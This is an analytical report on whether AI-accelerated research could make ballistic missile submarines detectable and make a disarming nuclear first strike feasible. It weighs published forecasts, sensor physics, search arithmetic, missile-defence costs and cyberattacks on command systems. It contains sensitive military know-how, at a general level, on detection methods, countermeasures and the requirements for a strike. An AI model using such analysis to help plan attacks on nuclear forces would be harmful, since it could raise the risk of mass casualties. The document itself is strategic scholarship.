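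Nobody outside can therefore settle how much of the acceleration AI caused. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share at under half. He uses a simple model in which

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45.

In this model, tripling labour alone makes progress 1.8 times as fast, while tripling both inputs makes it three times as fast. Tadepalli argues that a company would buy more computing power to test ideas if its researchers became more productive, and that METR's estimate attributes the effect of those purchases to AI. The dispute is partly about how to define AI's contribution, since Anthropic would have bought the extra computing power because of AI. But the distinction has practical consequences for a defence ministry, which could use the same AI but would still have to pay for its own experiments.

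Cotra estimates that a roughly tenfold increase in effective labour from AI would only double the overall pace of progress. She reasons that software improvements would have to arrive two to three times as fast, because growth in training computing power supplies the rest of the progress. If labour and experiments matter about equally, this requires four to nine times as much effective labour, and researchers need still more as they use up the easier ideas. Anthropic's staff reported about twelve times as much in informal polls, but METR treated those answers as very weak evidence.

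### A century of science in ten years

The best-known illustration of how faster science could affect nuclear deterrence comes from an OpenAI paper, *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026). Pruet and colleagues interviewed senior national security leaders and experts on the economics of AI, none of whom felt confident that they could predict the future of AI and security. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, described decision-makers torn between claims that AI would end the human race and claims that it could not add four-digit numbers. Pruet and colleagues do not predict dates or how capable AI will become. They argue that experts can reasonably disagree and that only a programme of research could reduce the uncertainty.

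Pruet and colleagues suppose, as an illustration, that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast. Ten years at that speed would bring a hundred years of progress at the old rate, so the science would reach in 2040 the level otherwise expected in 2130. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class ballistic missile submarines. Pruet and colleagues write that before the last one first deploys, the science would be fifty years beyond the level once expected at the end of that submarine's service life, which implies that it would retire in about 2080. Designers have to guess what sensors a submarine will face over its whole life, and in this scenario their guess would be out of date before all twelve were in service.

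The result depends heavily on the assumed tenfold speed-up. The table repeats the calculation for smaller speed-ups, including METR's low, central and high figures for AI development at Anthropic. There is no evidence that those figures apply to undersea sensing.

| Speed-up from 2030 | Progress by 2040, in years at the old rate | Year in which the science reaches the level once expected in 2080 |
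| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10 | 2080 |
| 1.3 times | 13 | 2068 |
| 2 times | 20 | 2055 |
| 3 times | 30 | 2047 |
| 10 times | 100 | 2035 |

Even a doubling would undermine the designers' guess, because the science of 2080 would arrive 25 years before the last submarine retired. That would still leave 25 years to respond, whereas a tenfold speed-up would leave five. If the speed-up grew steadily from none in 2030 to tenfold in 2040, the decade would bring 55 years of progress, rather than the 100 that a tenfold speed-up throughout would bring. A century of progress might not produce a way to find submarines, because it would also improve ways of hiding them.

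Pruet and colleagues do not claim that a tenfold speed-up is likely. They quote the Microsoft chief executive's goal of fitting the next 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25, which is also a tenfold speed-up. They contrast this with the view of the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan that AI could slow science down by drawing accurate predictions from flawed theories, which would keep those theories in use for longer. Pruet and colleagues think the case for faster science is getting stronger but say that there are very few measurements and no sound way to project them. Another reason to treat the factor of ten as an assumption to test is that OpenAI sells the technology.

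### From AI research to naval research

AI has improved fastest where a computer can check the answer. A mathematician can use the proof checker Lean to find which step of a proof has failed, and a programmer can run the code. Pruet and colleagues conclude from the past fifteen years that deep learning will solve any problem for which people can measure success, given enough data and computing power. Computers can also check results in some undersea sensing research. Engineers have long tried to use AI to pick out the faint magnetic trace of a submarine's hull from background noise and to combine signals from several kinds of sensor. With good recordings, researchers can test new algorithms for these tasks on a computer, so AI that speeds up software research in general could soon speed up this work.

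Developing a new kind of sensor would be harder to speed up. Sensors made from superconductors (materials that carry electricity without resistance) are exceptionally sensitive to the magnetic disturbance from a metal hull, and versions that worked at higher temperatures would be more practical at sea. AI is beginning to look useful in the search for such materials, but Pruet and colleagues found no confirmed breakthrough. Even after AI proposes a material, people have to make it, build it into a sensor and test it against a real submarine in different waters, and AI cannot make those sea trials run faster.

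Slow experiments limit how much AI can speed up research. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, points out that if the other parts of a programming job are a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise output only up to a fixed limit. If sea trials and laboratory work take up half of a research programme and AI makes the other half instantaneous, the programme runs twice as fast. For it to run ten times as fast, as in OpenAI's illustration, physical work could take up no more than a tenth of the original time. Tadepalli's formula is less restrictive because it assumes that extra thought can make up for missing experiments. If it applied to undersea sensing, which nobody has shown, a navy with ten times the research labour and no more experiments would advance 3.5 times as fast. It would need about 66 times the labour to advance ten times as fast.

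Those who expect rapid progress would answer that AI could reduce the number of experiments needed. If an AI system could predict which materials would fail, a laboratory would not have to make them, and Pruet and colleagues cite evidence that AI can already be better than people at predicting the outcomes of experiments. Kapoor and Narayanan's worry applies here, because a model may predict well within the range of past experiments but badly outside it, where a new sensor would have to work. The disagreement depends on how many physical tests a programme would still need after AI had chosen the most promising ones. That number surely differs between cleaning up a noisy signal and inventing a new instrument, and a defence ministry would learn more from an estimate of it than from another forecast of AGI.

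Limited data is another obstacle. Mathematicians can work from published theorems, but navies keep their recordings of submarines secret, and few recordings may exist of a rival's newest submarine. Secrecy would slow a commercial laboratory more than a government, which could run a model on its own classified archive. AI might also get round some secrecy by piecing together protected facts from public ones, though Pruet and colleagues list this among the open questions. Such inference would help more with facts already scattered across existing sources than with measurements nobody has taken.

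Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, thinks the most important factor is how well armed forces absorb AI. He told Pruet and colleagues that a feast is no use to someone whose jaw is wired shut. The US Defense Department is trying to speed up adoption, and its January 2026 strategy aims for an "AI-first" force in every part of the military (CNAS, 2026). An order to adopt AI could speed up the use of new software on sensors that a navy already owns. It would help much less with a sensor that requires new ships, cables or aircraft, because the navy would still have to buy and build them. Slow procurement holds up the deployment stage, so it can delay the arrival date by years without slowing the science.

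## When could ballistic missile submarines become findable?

Analysts have given unusually definite answers about when ballistic missile submarines could become findable. David Stupples, who directs electronic warfare research at City St George's, University of London, wrote in 2025 that the oceans may become transparent to sensors by the 2030s. Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues at the Australian National University put the chance of this at 80 per cent by the 2050s (*Transparent Oceans?*, 2020). Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable second-strike forces for "20 years and beyond" (*Undersea nuclear forces*, 2025). Sanchez thinks a threat to them is highly unlikely in the coming decades (*Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, 2026).

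These analysts mean different things by finding a submarine. An attack submarine (one that hunts ships and other submarines) finds a missile submarine if it happens to hear one, but a government planning a disarming first strike has to know where all of its enemy's missile submarines are at the same time.

### Why submarines are hard to find

American missile submarines patrol tens of millions of square kilometres of the Atlantic and Pacific, and each is only about 170 metres long. Radar is little use for finding them because radio waves barely penetrate seawater, as Indo-Pacific Outlook, a University of Hawaii publication, explains. Sound travels much better through water, so navies search for submarines mostly by listening for them.

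Designers therefore isolate a submarine's machinery from its hull and make its propeller as quiet as they can. According to Stefanick, who has worked on undersea warfare since 1985, nuclear submarines are so hard to hear that they occasionally collide. A British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic in 2009. The sea is also noisy, and in the deep South China Sea the noise can vary by a factor of 100 between winter and summer.

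Chinese naval researchers have estimated how far away American equipment could hear a Chinese submarine in the Miyako Strait, one of China's main exits to the Pacific. A listening array towed behind a ship could detect a slow submarine at 1 to 6 kilometres and a fast one at up to 49 kilometres. A large array on the seabed could detect the slow submarine at 5 to 63 kilometres, but the strait is 250 kilometres wide.

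Detection software also has to classify faint signals as submarines or noise, thousands or millions of times an hour. If, to use invented numbers, it classified a million signals an hour and mistook noise for a submarine once in every 100,000, it would produce ten false alarms an hour. Operators can make it less sensitive, but it will then miss more real submarines. Better AI improves this trade-off but doesn't remove it. Stefanick points out that once false alarms become dense enough, tracking software can lose its targets even with unlimited computing power.

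### What AI adds to each way of searching

Passive sonar listens without emitting sound, so it does not give the listener away, but it reveals only the direction of a noise and at best a rough distance. AI can learn to pick out a submarine's faint sound from background noise. Sanchez thought this was the only technology he examined that could improve detection, and he judged the gain evolutionary rather than revolutionary. Stefanick reads the research similarly. Neural networks seem to work best when combined with models of ocean physics, and they still do worse as the signal gets fainter relative to the noise. They also need data from the waters where they will operate, which a navy can collect far more easily near its own coast than near an enemy's.

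Active sonar sends a pulse of sound and listens for the echo, so it can find a silent submarine. But the submarine can usually hear the pulse from much further away than the searcher can detect the echo, which gives it time to leave. Navies can partly solve this by placing silent receivers far from the source. Stupples expects AI to combine data from many transmitters and receivers and work out a submarine's position in real time. Each receiver may still cover little water, however. In the Yellow Sea, for example, one type of active sonar has a range of about 3.5 to 5 kilometres, depending on the season and the sonar's depth, though longer ranges are possible.

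A steel hull also distorts the Earth's magnetic field, and an aircraft can detect this from about a kilometre away. The distortion shrinks with the cube of the distance, so detecting the same hull at 10 kilometres takes a sensor 1,000 times as sensitive, and at 30 kilometres one 27,000 times as sensitive. Stupples thinks that quantum magnetometers, which use quantum effects to measure very weak fields, could in theory reach tens of kilometres. Stefanick cites no claim longer than 6 kilometres, and he adds that a more sensitive instrument would be very easy to fool with decoys. Sanchez went further in an earlier talk at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies* (an SSBN is a ballistic missile submarine), arguing that quantum sensors do not address the limits that matter today. AI could subtract some of the magnetic background,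 probably best where a navy had already mapped it.

Satellites can sometimes detect a submarine's wake when it spreads up to the surface, using synthetic aperture radar, which builds a detailed image from many radar echoes. The United States and the Soviet Union worked extensively on this method from the 1970s. It works best on a fast, shallow submarine in calm weather, but a missile submarine on patrol is slow and deep. Stefanick found no evidence that a satellite could reliably detect such a submarine without many false alarms. AI is good at finding faint patterns in images and might extend the method to somewhat slower or deeper submarines, but it cannot detect a wake that doesn't reach the surface.

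Lasers have a similar problem with cloud, which typically covers more than half of the sky over the Taiwan Strait. They also need a lot of power. A satellite in low orbit travels about 7,000 metres a second, so it would have to fire about 2,000 pulses a second to hit a 10-metre-wide target with three of them. Stefanick calculates that this requires a two-kilowatt laser at one joule per pulse, and laser weapons start at about ten kilowatts. AI could help to reject false reflections, but anything else of the same size in the water would still look like a submarine.

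AI may help underwater drones more than it helps any of these sensors, because software would have to do the work of a crew. The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* treats drones that can track American missile submarines as inevitable. Slow drones are hard for a submarine to hear, and a submarine that used active sonar to look for them would reveal itself. The US Navy's Sea Hunter, an uncrewed surface vessel, has already followed a diesel-electric submarine for extended periods.

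Stefanick thinks that energy and communication are bigger obstacles than piloting. Chinese researchers estimated that a large drone with an improved power system could travel about 2,780 kilometres at 9.3 kilometres an hour, enough for less than two weeks of pursuit. Drones would therefore have to take over from one another, and a replacement would have to be close enough to receive the signal. If they could signal over 10 kilometres, which he considers generous, an attacker would need about 100,000 drones to cover 10 million square kilometres. The number falls with the square of the signalling range, so 1,000 drones would be enough at 100 kilometres. Quiet, long-range underwater communication would therefore help an attacker more than better piloting software.

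Assessing each detection method separately may underestimate AI, because it could also combine signals that are too weak to mean anything alone. Stupples' case rests mainly on this possibility. He imagines software merging reports from satellites, drone ships and fibre-optic seabed cables, which can also work as microphones. Stefanick agrees that independent sensors make tracking easier. But they have to send their data somewhere, and a defender can jam the links, cut the cables or feed the sensors false signals. AI could also help generate the false signals, although a loudspeaker playing a recording of a submarine is already a fairly good decoy.

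### How the analysts reached their dates

| Source | Judgement | Method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stupples | Oceans may be transparent by the 2030s | Essay on trends in sensors, drones and AI, without calculations |
| Bradbury and colleagues | 80 per cent chance of transparent oceans by the 2050s | Expert judgements and 16 papers, combined by software |
| Stefanick | Missile submarines reliable for 20 years and beyond | Physics of each sensor, search arithmetic and countermeasures |
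| Sanchez | Threat highly unlikely in the coming decades | Order-of-magnitude calculations for each technology |

To produce the Australian figure, the only probability in the table, Bradbury and colleagues held a two-day workshop in May 2019. They chose the 2050s as the date to ask about because the next generation of missile submarines would be in service by then. They "had to choose a point in the future to forecast to", according to ANU Reporter's *Progress in detection tech could render submarines useless by the 2050s*. They defined a transparent ocean as one in which sensors can detect large anomalous objects such as submarines, which is much easier than tracking a whole fleet.

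They identified ten developments that would affect the answer, including better batteries, underwater communication, new sensors and new ways of hiding. They first gave each development a 50 per cent chance of succeeding, and used the same starting probability for the main question. Next they judged how strongly one development would affect another by estimating the chance that the second would succeed if the first did. They generally used 90 per cent for fields that had advanced rapidly, such as computing, and 75 per cent for those that had advanced steadily, such as batteries. For example, if batteries became good enough to power a dense network of sensors, they thought there was a 75 per cent chance that the network's drones would be good enough too.

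Finally, they rated 16 publications for reliability and turned each one into an opinion about one or more of the developments. A program called Intelfuze combined all this using subjective logic, a kind of probability calculus that also tracks how uncertain each probability is. They ran the program four times.

| Assumption | Chance that the oceans become transparent | Certainty score |
| --- | --- | --- |
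| All developments included | 80% | 79% |
| No advantage from geography | 71% | 70% |
| No progress in hiding submarines | 88% | 77% |
| Neither | 83% | 65% |

Bradbury and colleagues concluded that by the 2050s, better ways of hiding submarines would lower the chance of detection only from "very likely" to "likely". They added that the task of staying hidden "may be insuperable".

Their inputs made a high figure almost certain. Apart from the papers on hiding, they read every publication as making success more likely than not, usually at 90 per cent. They gave new sensors a 90 per cent chance of detecting the next generation of quiet submarines, based partly on a paper about identifying sharks from DNA in seawater. That is a real advance in analysing seawater, but it is far from locating a moving submarine. They also used *The Emerging Era in Undersea Warfare* (2015), Bryan Clark's report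 for the Washington research group CSBA, as evidence on eight of the ten developments, so any excess optimism in it would have affected all eight estimates. Clark later wrote for the Hudson Institute that new sonar technologies alone will not make the oceans transparent.

The 80 per cent figure is therefore best treated as a structured record of what nine authors believed. They were wary of the numbers and preferred to report their results in words. Later accounts were less careful. Roger Bradbury wrote that the submarine era "will likely come to an end in the 2050s", and *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) quotes a Guardian article suggesting that Australia's planned submarines could be obsolete when they enter the water in the 2040s. The same university project had published a report by the naval scholar Norman Friedman eight months before the study, and it concluded that missile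 submarines were likely to become less vulnerable.

### Known physics and unknown inventions

Stefanick and Sanchez start from physical effects that scientists already understand and ask how much each could help a searcher find submarines. This method works well over ten or twenty years, because a navy that will deploy a new sensor across an ocean by 2040 probably needs to know the underlying physics now. It is weaker over thirty years, because nobody can calculate the range of a sensor that depends on an undiscovered effect. If AI made sensing research ten times as fast, as in OpenAI's illustration, the method would become unreliable much sooner.

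Bradbury and colleagues wanted to allow for such surprises. They argue that nobody can project science in detail more than about a decade ahead, and cite lasers and gene editing as discoveries with unforeseen effects. They assumed that new science would mostly help the searchers, but expecting surprises doesn't show which side will benefit, because someone could equally well discover a new way of hiding. Stefanick assumes that new science will mostly help the submarines stay hidden, because a navy can install and maintain new equipment more cheaply near its own ports than in distant waters. This reason is good for the next generation or two of equipment but gets weaker after that.

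Their dates hardly conflict. Stefanick's twenty-year period ends in 2045, so missile submarines could stay secure throughout it and become detectable in the 2050s. The main disagreement is over the 2030s. Stupples says only that the oceans "may" be transparent by then, and he calls the idea technically ambitious. His date deserves the least weight of the four because he gives no ranges, numbers of sensors or construction times, and an ocean-wide network would take years to build even if every component worked today.

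### Finding one submarine or all of them

Stefanick imagines ten American attack submarines hunting five missile submarines across 3 million square kilometres, roughly the area in which either Russia or China keeps its boats. He makes the hunt easy. The hunters know which fifth of the area each boat is in, detect everything within 10 kilometres, have no false alarms and meet no resistance. Two hunters moving at 10 kilometres an hour could cover one boat's share of the area in about 63 days. But the boat is moving too, and may slip into water they have already searched. The chance of finding it within *t* days is therefore about

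1 − e^(−t/63).

A drone could find one submarine without changing much for deterrence, because finding all of them would take far longer. In the first week, the hunters would have a 43 per cent chance of finding at least one of the five boats and less than a 1 in 70,000 chance of finding them all. After 60 days, they would be almost certain (99 per cent) to have found at least one but would have only about a 10 per cent chance of having found all five. Even after 180 days, the chance of having found all five would be 77 per cent.

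By the same formula, if better AI doubled the detection range to 20 kilometres, the chance of finding all five boats within 60 days would rise from about 10 to 45 per cent. An incremental improvement could therefore make a big difference in a long war. It would matter much less to an attacker who had to act quickly, since even a tenfold increase in range would give only a 14 per cent chance of finding all five within a week. The attacker would also have to keep tracking the first boat while searching for the last, and finding the boats is only one part of a disarming strike.

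### Some fleets are more exposed than others

American missile submarines patrol an area at least ten times as large. At the same search rate, finding five of them with the same confidence would take about five years. They are also probably the quietest nuclear submarines in the world.

Russia and China keep their missile submarines in bastions, which are waters close to home that their aircraft, ships, mines and seabed sensors can protect. The longer an attack submarine searches a bastion, the more likely it is to pass one of the defender's sensors. Russia and China use bastions partly because their missile submarines are easier to hear and have to leave port near American allies. *Exposed Undersea* (Martinson 2025) reports how exposed some Chinese naval officers think China's "not-so-silent" submarines are to American surveillance. It is unclear how exposed they are today. In 2009 US naval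 intelligence rated China's main missile submarine noisier than a late-Soviet attack submarine, but Chinese sources claim that newer versions are quieter.

China is also building its own sensors. In *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent*, Graham and Singer describe a five-layer network from the seabed to space that China plans to extend across several seas. Asia Times reports that Chinese articles credit such a system with cutting the survival of enemy submarines to 5 per cent. It also cites Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute in London, who caution that this would take many interconnected sensors and presumably a lot of data on how each target sounds. The network threatens American attack submarines near China long before it threatens missile submarines, which can hit targets from thousands of miles away and so don't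 need to come close.

### Vulnerability can open and close

During the Cold War, whether missile submarines could be found depended on which country operated them. American attack submarines did not need to search for Soviet missile submarines because they could follow them from port. This was possible because the Soviet boats were much noisier than American ones. Admiral David Jeremiah, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, later recalled that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were", with an attack submarine following each boat at sea. The Soviet Navy could not do the same. In 1972 the CIA judged that Soviet officers probably saw trailing Western missile submarines as risky and unworkable.

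The American advantage did not last. The Soviet Union built quieter submarines and moved its missile boats into bastions, and the American attack submarine force shrank from 96 boats in 1985 to 50 in 2022. In 2021 an American general said Russia's newest attack submarines were nearly as quiet as American ones. Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain its former lead in listening. James Fanell, a retired US naval intelligence officer, told Congress in 2018 that the navy should follow every Chinese missile submarine on patrol, because it could not be sure of finding them once a crisis began.

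Something similar happened in the Second World War. Allied radar made German submarines easy to find on the surface, until snorkels, better radar warning receivers and very short radio messages allowed them to stay underwater and keep quiet. According to CSBA, these inventions effectively ended that phase of the contest, but Germany could not field them in useful numbers before the war ended.

A forecast would be more useful if it specified the searching country, the target fleet and the period, because a single arrival date cannot describe this history. For example, it could give the chance that in 2040 the United States could follow every Chinese missile submarine at sea for a month, and the chance that it could still do so five years later.

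### Evidence that would change the forecasts

Stefanick and Sanchez should become less confident that submarines will stay hard to find if a satellite or aircraft repeatedly detected a slow, deep nuclear submarine in the open ocean, in different weather, with few false alarms. Drones that could exchange quiet messages over 100 kilometres would also be important evidence, as would a drone that followed a nuclear submarine for weeks without its crew noticing. Finding or tracking a diesel-electric submarine near the coast would be much weaker evidence.

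A navy that achieved any of this would try to keep it secret. Sanchez based his judgement of AI on unclassified research, and Stefanick's paper had to pass a Pentagon security review, so the lack of publicly reported breakthroughs is only modest evidence that none has happened. Governments' behaviour may be more revealing. If the United States began to escort its missile submarines or keep them in protected waters, it would probably have learned something that outside analysts had not. Stefanick also points out that an ocean-wide sensor network would be hard to hide because it would need many satellites, cables and maintenance ships.

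Forecasts of transparent oceans should move later if quantum magnetometers still cannot detect a hull beyond a few kilometres in sea trials, or if quieter submarines cancel out each improvement in sonar. If Stupples' forecast is right, at least one working network should be able to follow a cooperative submarine across a large stretch of open ocean by the early 2030s. The Australian estimate is harder to test because its date is so distant, but anyone could rerun its model with measurements in place of assumptions. Underwater communication and batteries would be good places to start, since Bradbury and colleagues assumed a 90 per cent chance of sufficient progress in both, and engineers can measure that progress every year.

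## Could AI make a disarming first strike possible?

Besides finding the enemy's submarines, a country attempting a disarming first strike would have to deal with silos, mobile launchers, bombers and any missiles that escaped. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that AI could make all of this affordable. Pimpale thinks AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s. A country far enough ahead in AI could then build what it needed before its rival had time to respond.

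### What the attacker would need

Pimpale lists six requirements, which the attacker would have to meet at the same time:

- stop the target country from launching on warning, meaning firing its missiles after its sensors report an attack but before the warheads land
- find and destroy its submarines
- find and destroy its mobile launchers
- destroy all its silos
- intercept any missiles that survive
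- overcome the nuclear taboo, the reluctance of leaders to use nuclear weapons at all

He argues that all of these are physically possible but have cost too much to meet on the necessary scale. Some need little help from AI. In a longer essay, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, he notes that missiles fired from submarines near the coast can already arrive in about ten minutes, while leaders would need at least 15 to assess an attack and order a response. More accurate missiles could carry smaller warheads, which he thinks might reduce deaths from millions to tens of thousands and so weaken the taboo. AI would matter most for finding hidden weapons and shooting down any missiles that survived the strike.

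Pimpale compares the two sides' spending using the cost-exchange ratio, which is how much one side must spend to cancel each dollar the other side spends. Suppose a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor that can stop it costs $10 million. A country building a missile shield then spends $10 for every $1 its enemy spends on missiles, and the enemy can always afford to overwhelm it. If AI cut the interceptor's cost to $100,000 while the missile still cost $1 million, the country would spend only 10 cents for every dollar its enemy spends.

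But that example needs a hundredfold fall in the price of an interceptor, and Pimpale forecasts a fall of about tenfold, which would make an interceptor cost $1 million, the same as the missile. The country with the shield would still have to spend more than its enemy if it had to fire several interceptors at each missile, or if the enemy added cheap decoys.

Even a tenfold cost cut is hard to justify from Pimpale's own evidence, the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development makes up 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, and office work such as finance and contracts another 21 or 22 per cent. The remaining 31 to 51 per cent is the direct cost of what they sell, including materials, welding, launch operations and some engineering. If AI made all the research and development and office work free, total costs would fall only two- to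 threefold. A tenfold cut would also require direct costs to fall by between two-thirds and four-fifths.

Pimpale thinks these costs could fall a lot, because much of a component's price pays for designing and testing it. For example, a star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand. The argument is plausible for a small electronic instrument made in small numbers, but less plausible for rocket bodies, propellant and concrete.

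### How Pimpale dates the danger

Pimpale sets his scenario between 2032 and 2038. He expects AI to be able to automate much software and design work by the mid-2030s, and so expects the hardware to become cheap then. The strike would become possible somewhat later, because he estimates that a country would need two to five years after gaining a sufficient lead in AI before it could carry out the strike. A country that gained its lead in 2035 would be ready between 2037 and 2040.

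The lead in AI would also have to last long enough to build what a disarming strike requires. Pimpale puts the current American lead over China at about seven months, so China would have equally good AI well before the United States had finished building. He expects one country to pull further ahead once governments guard AI secrets more closely and AI helps improve itself, but he is very unsure which country.

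The date depends most on the assumption that AI will speed up production as well as design. Pimpale calls the fall in cost "the central uncertainty" for missile defence. He also acknowledges that much manufacturing knowledge is unwritten, which makes it hard to train an AI system on. An attacker would need 100,000 reliable interceptors, which require factories, suppliers and rocket launches as well as a good design. If producing and launching them took 15 years and the rest of his argument held, the date would move from the late 2030s to about 2050. The first real test may be the price of the interceptors for Golden Dome, the missile shield that the United States is developing.

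Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, think that nuclear deterrence will probably survive. They made their case in *Foreign Affairs* and then in an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, which *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* (Rodriguez, 2026) summarises. In the interview, they said that a target country has cheap ways to protect each kind of weapon, while the attacker has to defeat all of them at once.

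### Mobile launchers

Mobile launchers are easier to find than submarines because they are visible to satellites. Russia and China carry long-range missiles on trucks, and in peacetime they keep most of these trucks in garrisons at known locations. Pimpale thinks a country could already build enough satellites to track trucks continuously across an entire enemy country, without help from AI. The United States plans to launch the first satellites of such a system in 2028. AI would mainly help analyze the data. Winter-Levy says the United States probably already collects more than its analysts can read, and has plenty of military parade photos of launchers that it could use to train software.

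Frequent sightings matter because the area in which a launcher could be hiding grows with the square of the time since the last sighting. Suppose a launcher drives at 40 kilometres an hour and a warhead takes ten minutes to arrive. If a satellite sees the launcher just as the attacker fires, the launcher could be anywhere in an area of about 140 square kilometres when the warhead lands. If the last sighting was 30 minutes earlier, roughly the interval Pimpale gives between radar satellite passes, the area is about 2,200 square kilometres, or 16 times as large. Hills and a lack of roads would reduce both figures. Doubling the launcher's speed makes the area four times as large, and Winter-Levy counts faster driving among the low-tech countermeasures.

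Both sides cite a 2025 paper on tracking mobile missiles by Thomas MacDonald, formerly of Carnegie and now at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. According to Lalwani, MacDonald describes countermeasures that range from decoy trucks and netting over roads to attacks on satellites in a crisis. Pimpale adds jamming, and hiding the missiles whenever a satellite passes, though hiding stops working once a satellite is always overhead. He thinks the best protection is to cover roads with metal mesh that blocks radar, with cloth on top to block cameras. He also thinks a country could put such countermeasures in place within a few months.

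Pimpale still thinks mobile launchers are at risk. An attacker that developed its satellites in secret could strike before the defender put up the mesh. A country that did respond in time would have to keep adding more elaborate tunnels and shelters, and would end up with an expensive, mostly fixed force instead of a cheap mobile one. The first problem is more serious. The second would make hiding launchers more expensive, but the attack would still fail if enough of them survived.

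### Missile defence

The attacker would have to shoot down any missiles that survived its first strike. The United States has 44 interceptors designed to protect the whole country from long-range missiles, and Pimpale gives each a 55 per cent chance of stopping a warhead. If their failures are independent, firing four at one warhead gives a 96 per cent chance of stopping it. At that rate, the 44 interceptors could engage 11 warheads, with a 63 per cent chance of stopping all of them. A single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy.

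Pimpale's solution is to build far more interceptors at far lower prices. A current American interceptor cost about $70 million in 2011. He thinks a company like SpaceX could make it for perhaps a quarter of that without AI, and that AI could cut the price roughly another sixfold, to about $3 million. Each interceptor's silo costs another $21 million, mostly for manual labour and materials, so he suggests housing interceptors in groups.

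Pimpale would also put interceptors in orbit, where they could hit a missile soon after launch, before it released its warheads. This revives Brilliant Pebbles, an American plan from 1987. Because most of the interceptors would be over the wrong part of the Earth at any moment, he assumes that stopping one missile takes 10,000 of them, and that stopping ten fired in quick succession from the same place takes 100,000. He estimates that building and launching 100,000 would cost about $20 billion. The table, which assumes that each interceptor weighs a tonne, shows how much this total depends on his prices.

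| Price assumptions | Launch | Interceptors | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pimpale's forecast: $100 per kilogram to launch, $100,000 per interceptor | $10bn | $10bn | $20bn |
| Current launch price of $1,600 per kilogram | $160bn | $10bn | $170bn |
| Interceptors at the 1988 estimate, adjusted for inflation | $10bn | $88–147bn | $98–157bn |
| Current launch price and 1988 estimate | $160bn | $88–147bn | $248–307bn |

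The United States spends more than $800 billion a year on defence, so it could pay even the highest of these totals over several years. But 100,000 interceptors would be enough to stop only ten missiles, and stopping 20 fired by one submarine would require 200,000. Winter-Levy mentions talk of spending far more, around $3.5 trillion over 20 years, on an American system that might stop North Korea's missiles but certainly not Russia's. That figure covers much more than orbiting interceptors, so the two are not directly comparable, but Pimpale's total is low enough that it needs support from real contracts.

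Winter-Levy, citing work by the physicist Laura Grego, thinks the country launching missiles has most of the advantages over the country trying to intercept them. The launching country can add decoys more cheaply than its enemy can add interceptors, fire from unexpected directions, or attack the missile defenses themselves. AI might become better at telling warheads from decoys, but it would have to learn from data about the launching country's missile tests, which that country can hide or falsify.

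Missile defences would also have to be almost perfect. Pimpale thinks it highly likely that improved ground-based interceptors could defend against 20 missiles carrying 16 warheads each. If they stopped 99 per cent of those 320 warheads, about three would still get through.

James Fearon, a political scientist, adds that nuclear weapons don't have to arrive by missile. He gives the example of Poseidon, the Russian underwater drone, in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. Pimpale thinks sonar and ordinary torpedoes could protect coastal cities from Poseidon. Fearon also mentions smuggled weapons, which an attacker would find very hard to rule out.

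### Nuclear command systems

An attacker might try to block the order to retaliate instead of stopping the missiles. Pimpale thinks AI R&D could help most directly with cyberattacks on warning and communications systems, because the work is almost entirely software and intelligence, but he also calls this route the hardest to guarantee. Winter-Levy considers such cyberattacks both the most plausible and the most uncertain way for AI to threaten command systems.

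METR's record for the length of software tasks that an AI model can complete roughly doubled in spring 2026. The test covers software work in general, but Pimpale cites the record-setting model, Anthropic's Mythos, as evidence that AI can now discover security flaws.

Such results are weak evidence of whether AI could disable a nuclear command system. Researchers test models on systems that they can reach and reset, so a model can fail and try again. Governments isolate their nuclear networks and keep the details secret. The American command system consists of more than 150 separate systems. Winter-Levy expects nuclear states to use several networks with different software and radio frequencies, and in places no digital technology. An attacker would have to practise on a copy, because the target might mistake an attempt on the real network for the start of a war. The copy would be only as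 accurate as the attacker's intelligence. The target could also use AI to find and repair flaws in its own systems.

In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) are less sure than Winter-Levy and Lalwani that deterrence would survive. They point out that nuclear weapons are simple by modern standards and are not connected to any network, so nobody can hack them directly. But they think advanced AI might be able to interfere with the systems that transmit launch orders.

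Even a successful cyberattack might only delay retaliation. Fearon expects any damage to communications to be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons. Some countries have also planned for the loss of their leaders. British missile submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens if Britain appears to have been destroyed. Russia has a system called Perimeter, which, according to Pimpale, can pass launch authority to a bunker. A half-hour delay could give the attacker enough time to destroy missiles in silos, but it would help little against a submarine the attacker hadn't found.

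### Making everything work at once

Five of Pimpale's six requirements are military tasks. If each has a 0.9 chance of success and they are independent, the chance that all five succeed is 0.59. If each has a 0.99 chance, the result is 0.95, which still leaves the attacker with about a 1 in 20 chance that at least one task fails.

The tasks are unlikely to be independent. The same satellites and software would help find both submarines and launchers, so those two tasks would tend to succeed or fail together. If all five always succeeded or failed together, the chance of complete success would rise from 0.59 to 0.9. Success at one task could also make another harder. An attacker that built a large missile shield, for instance, might frighten its rival into sending its launchers out of their garrisons. If no two tasks ever failed together, the chance of complete success would fall to 0.5.

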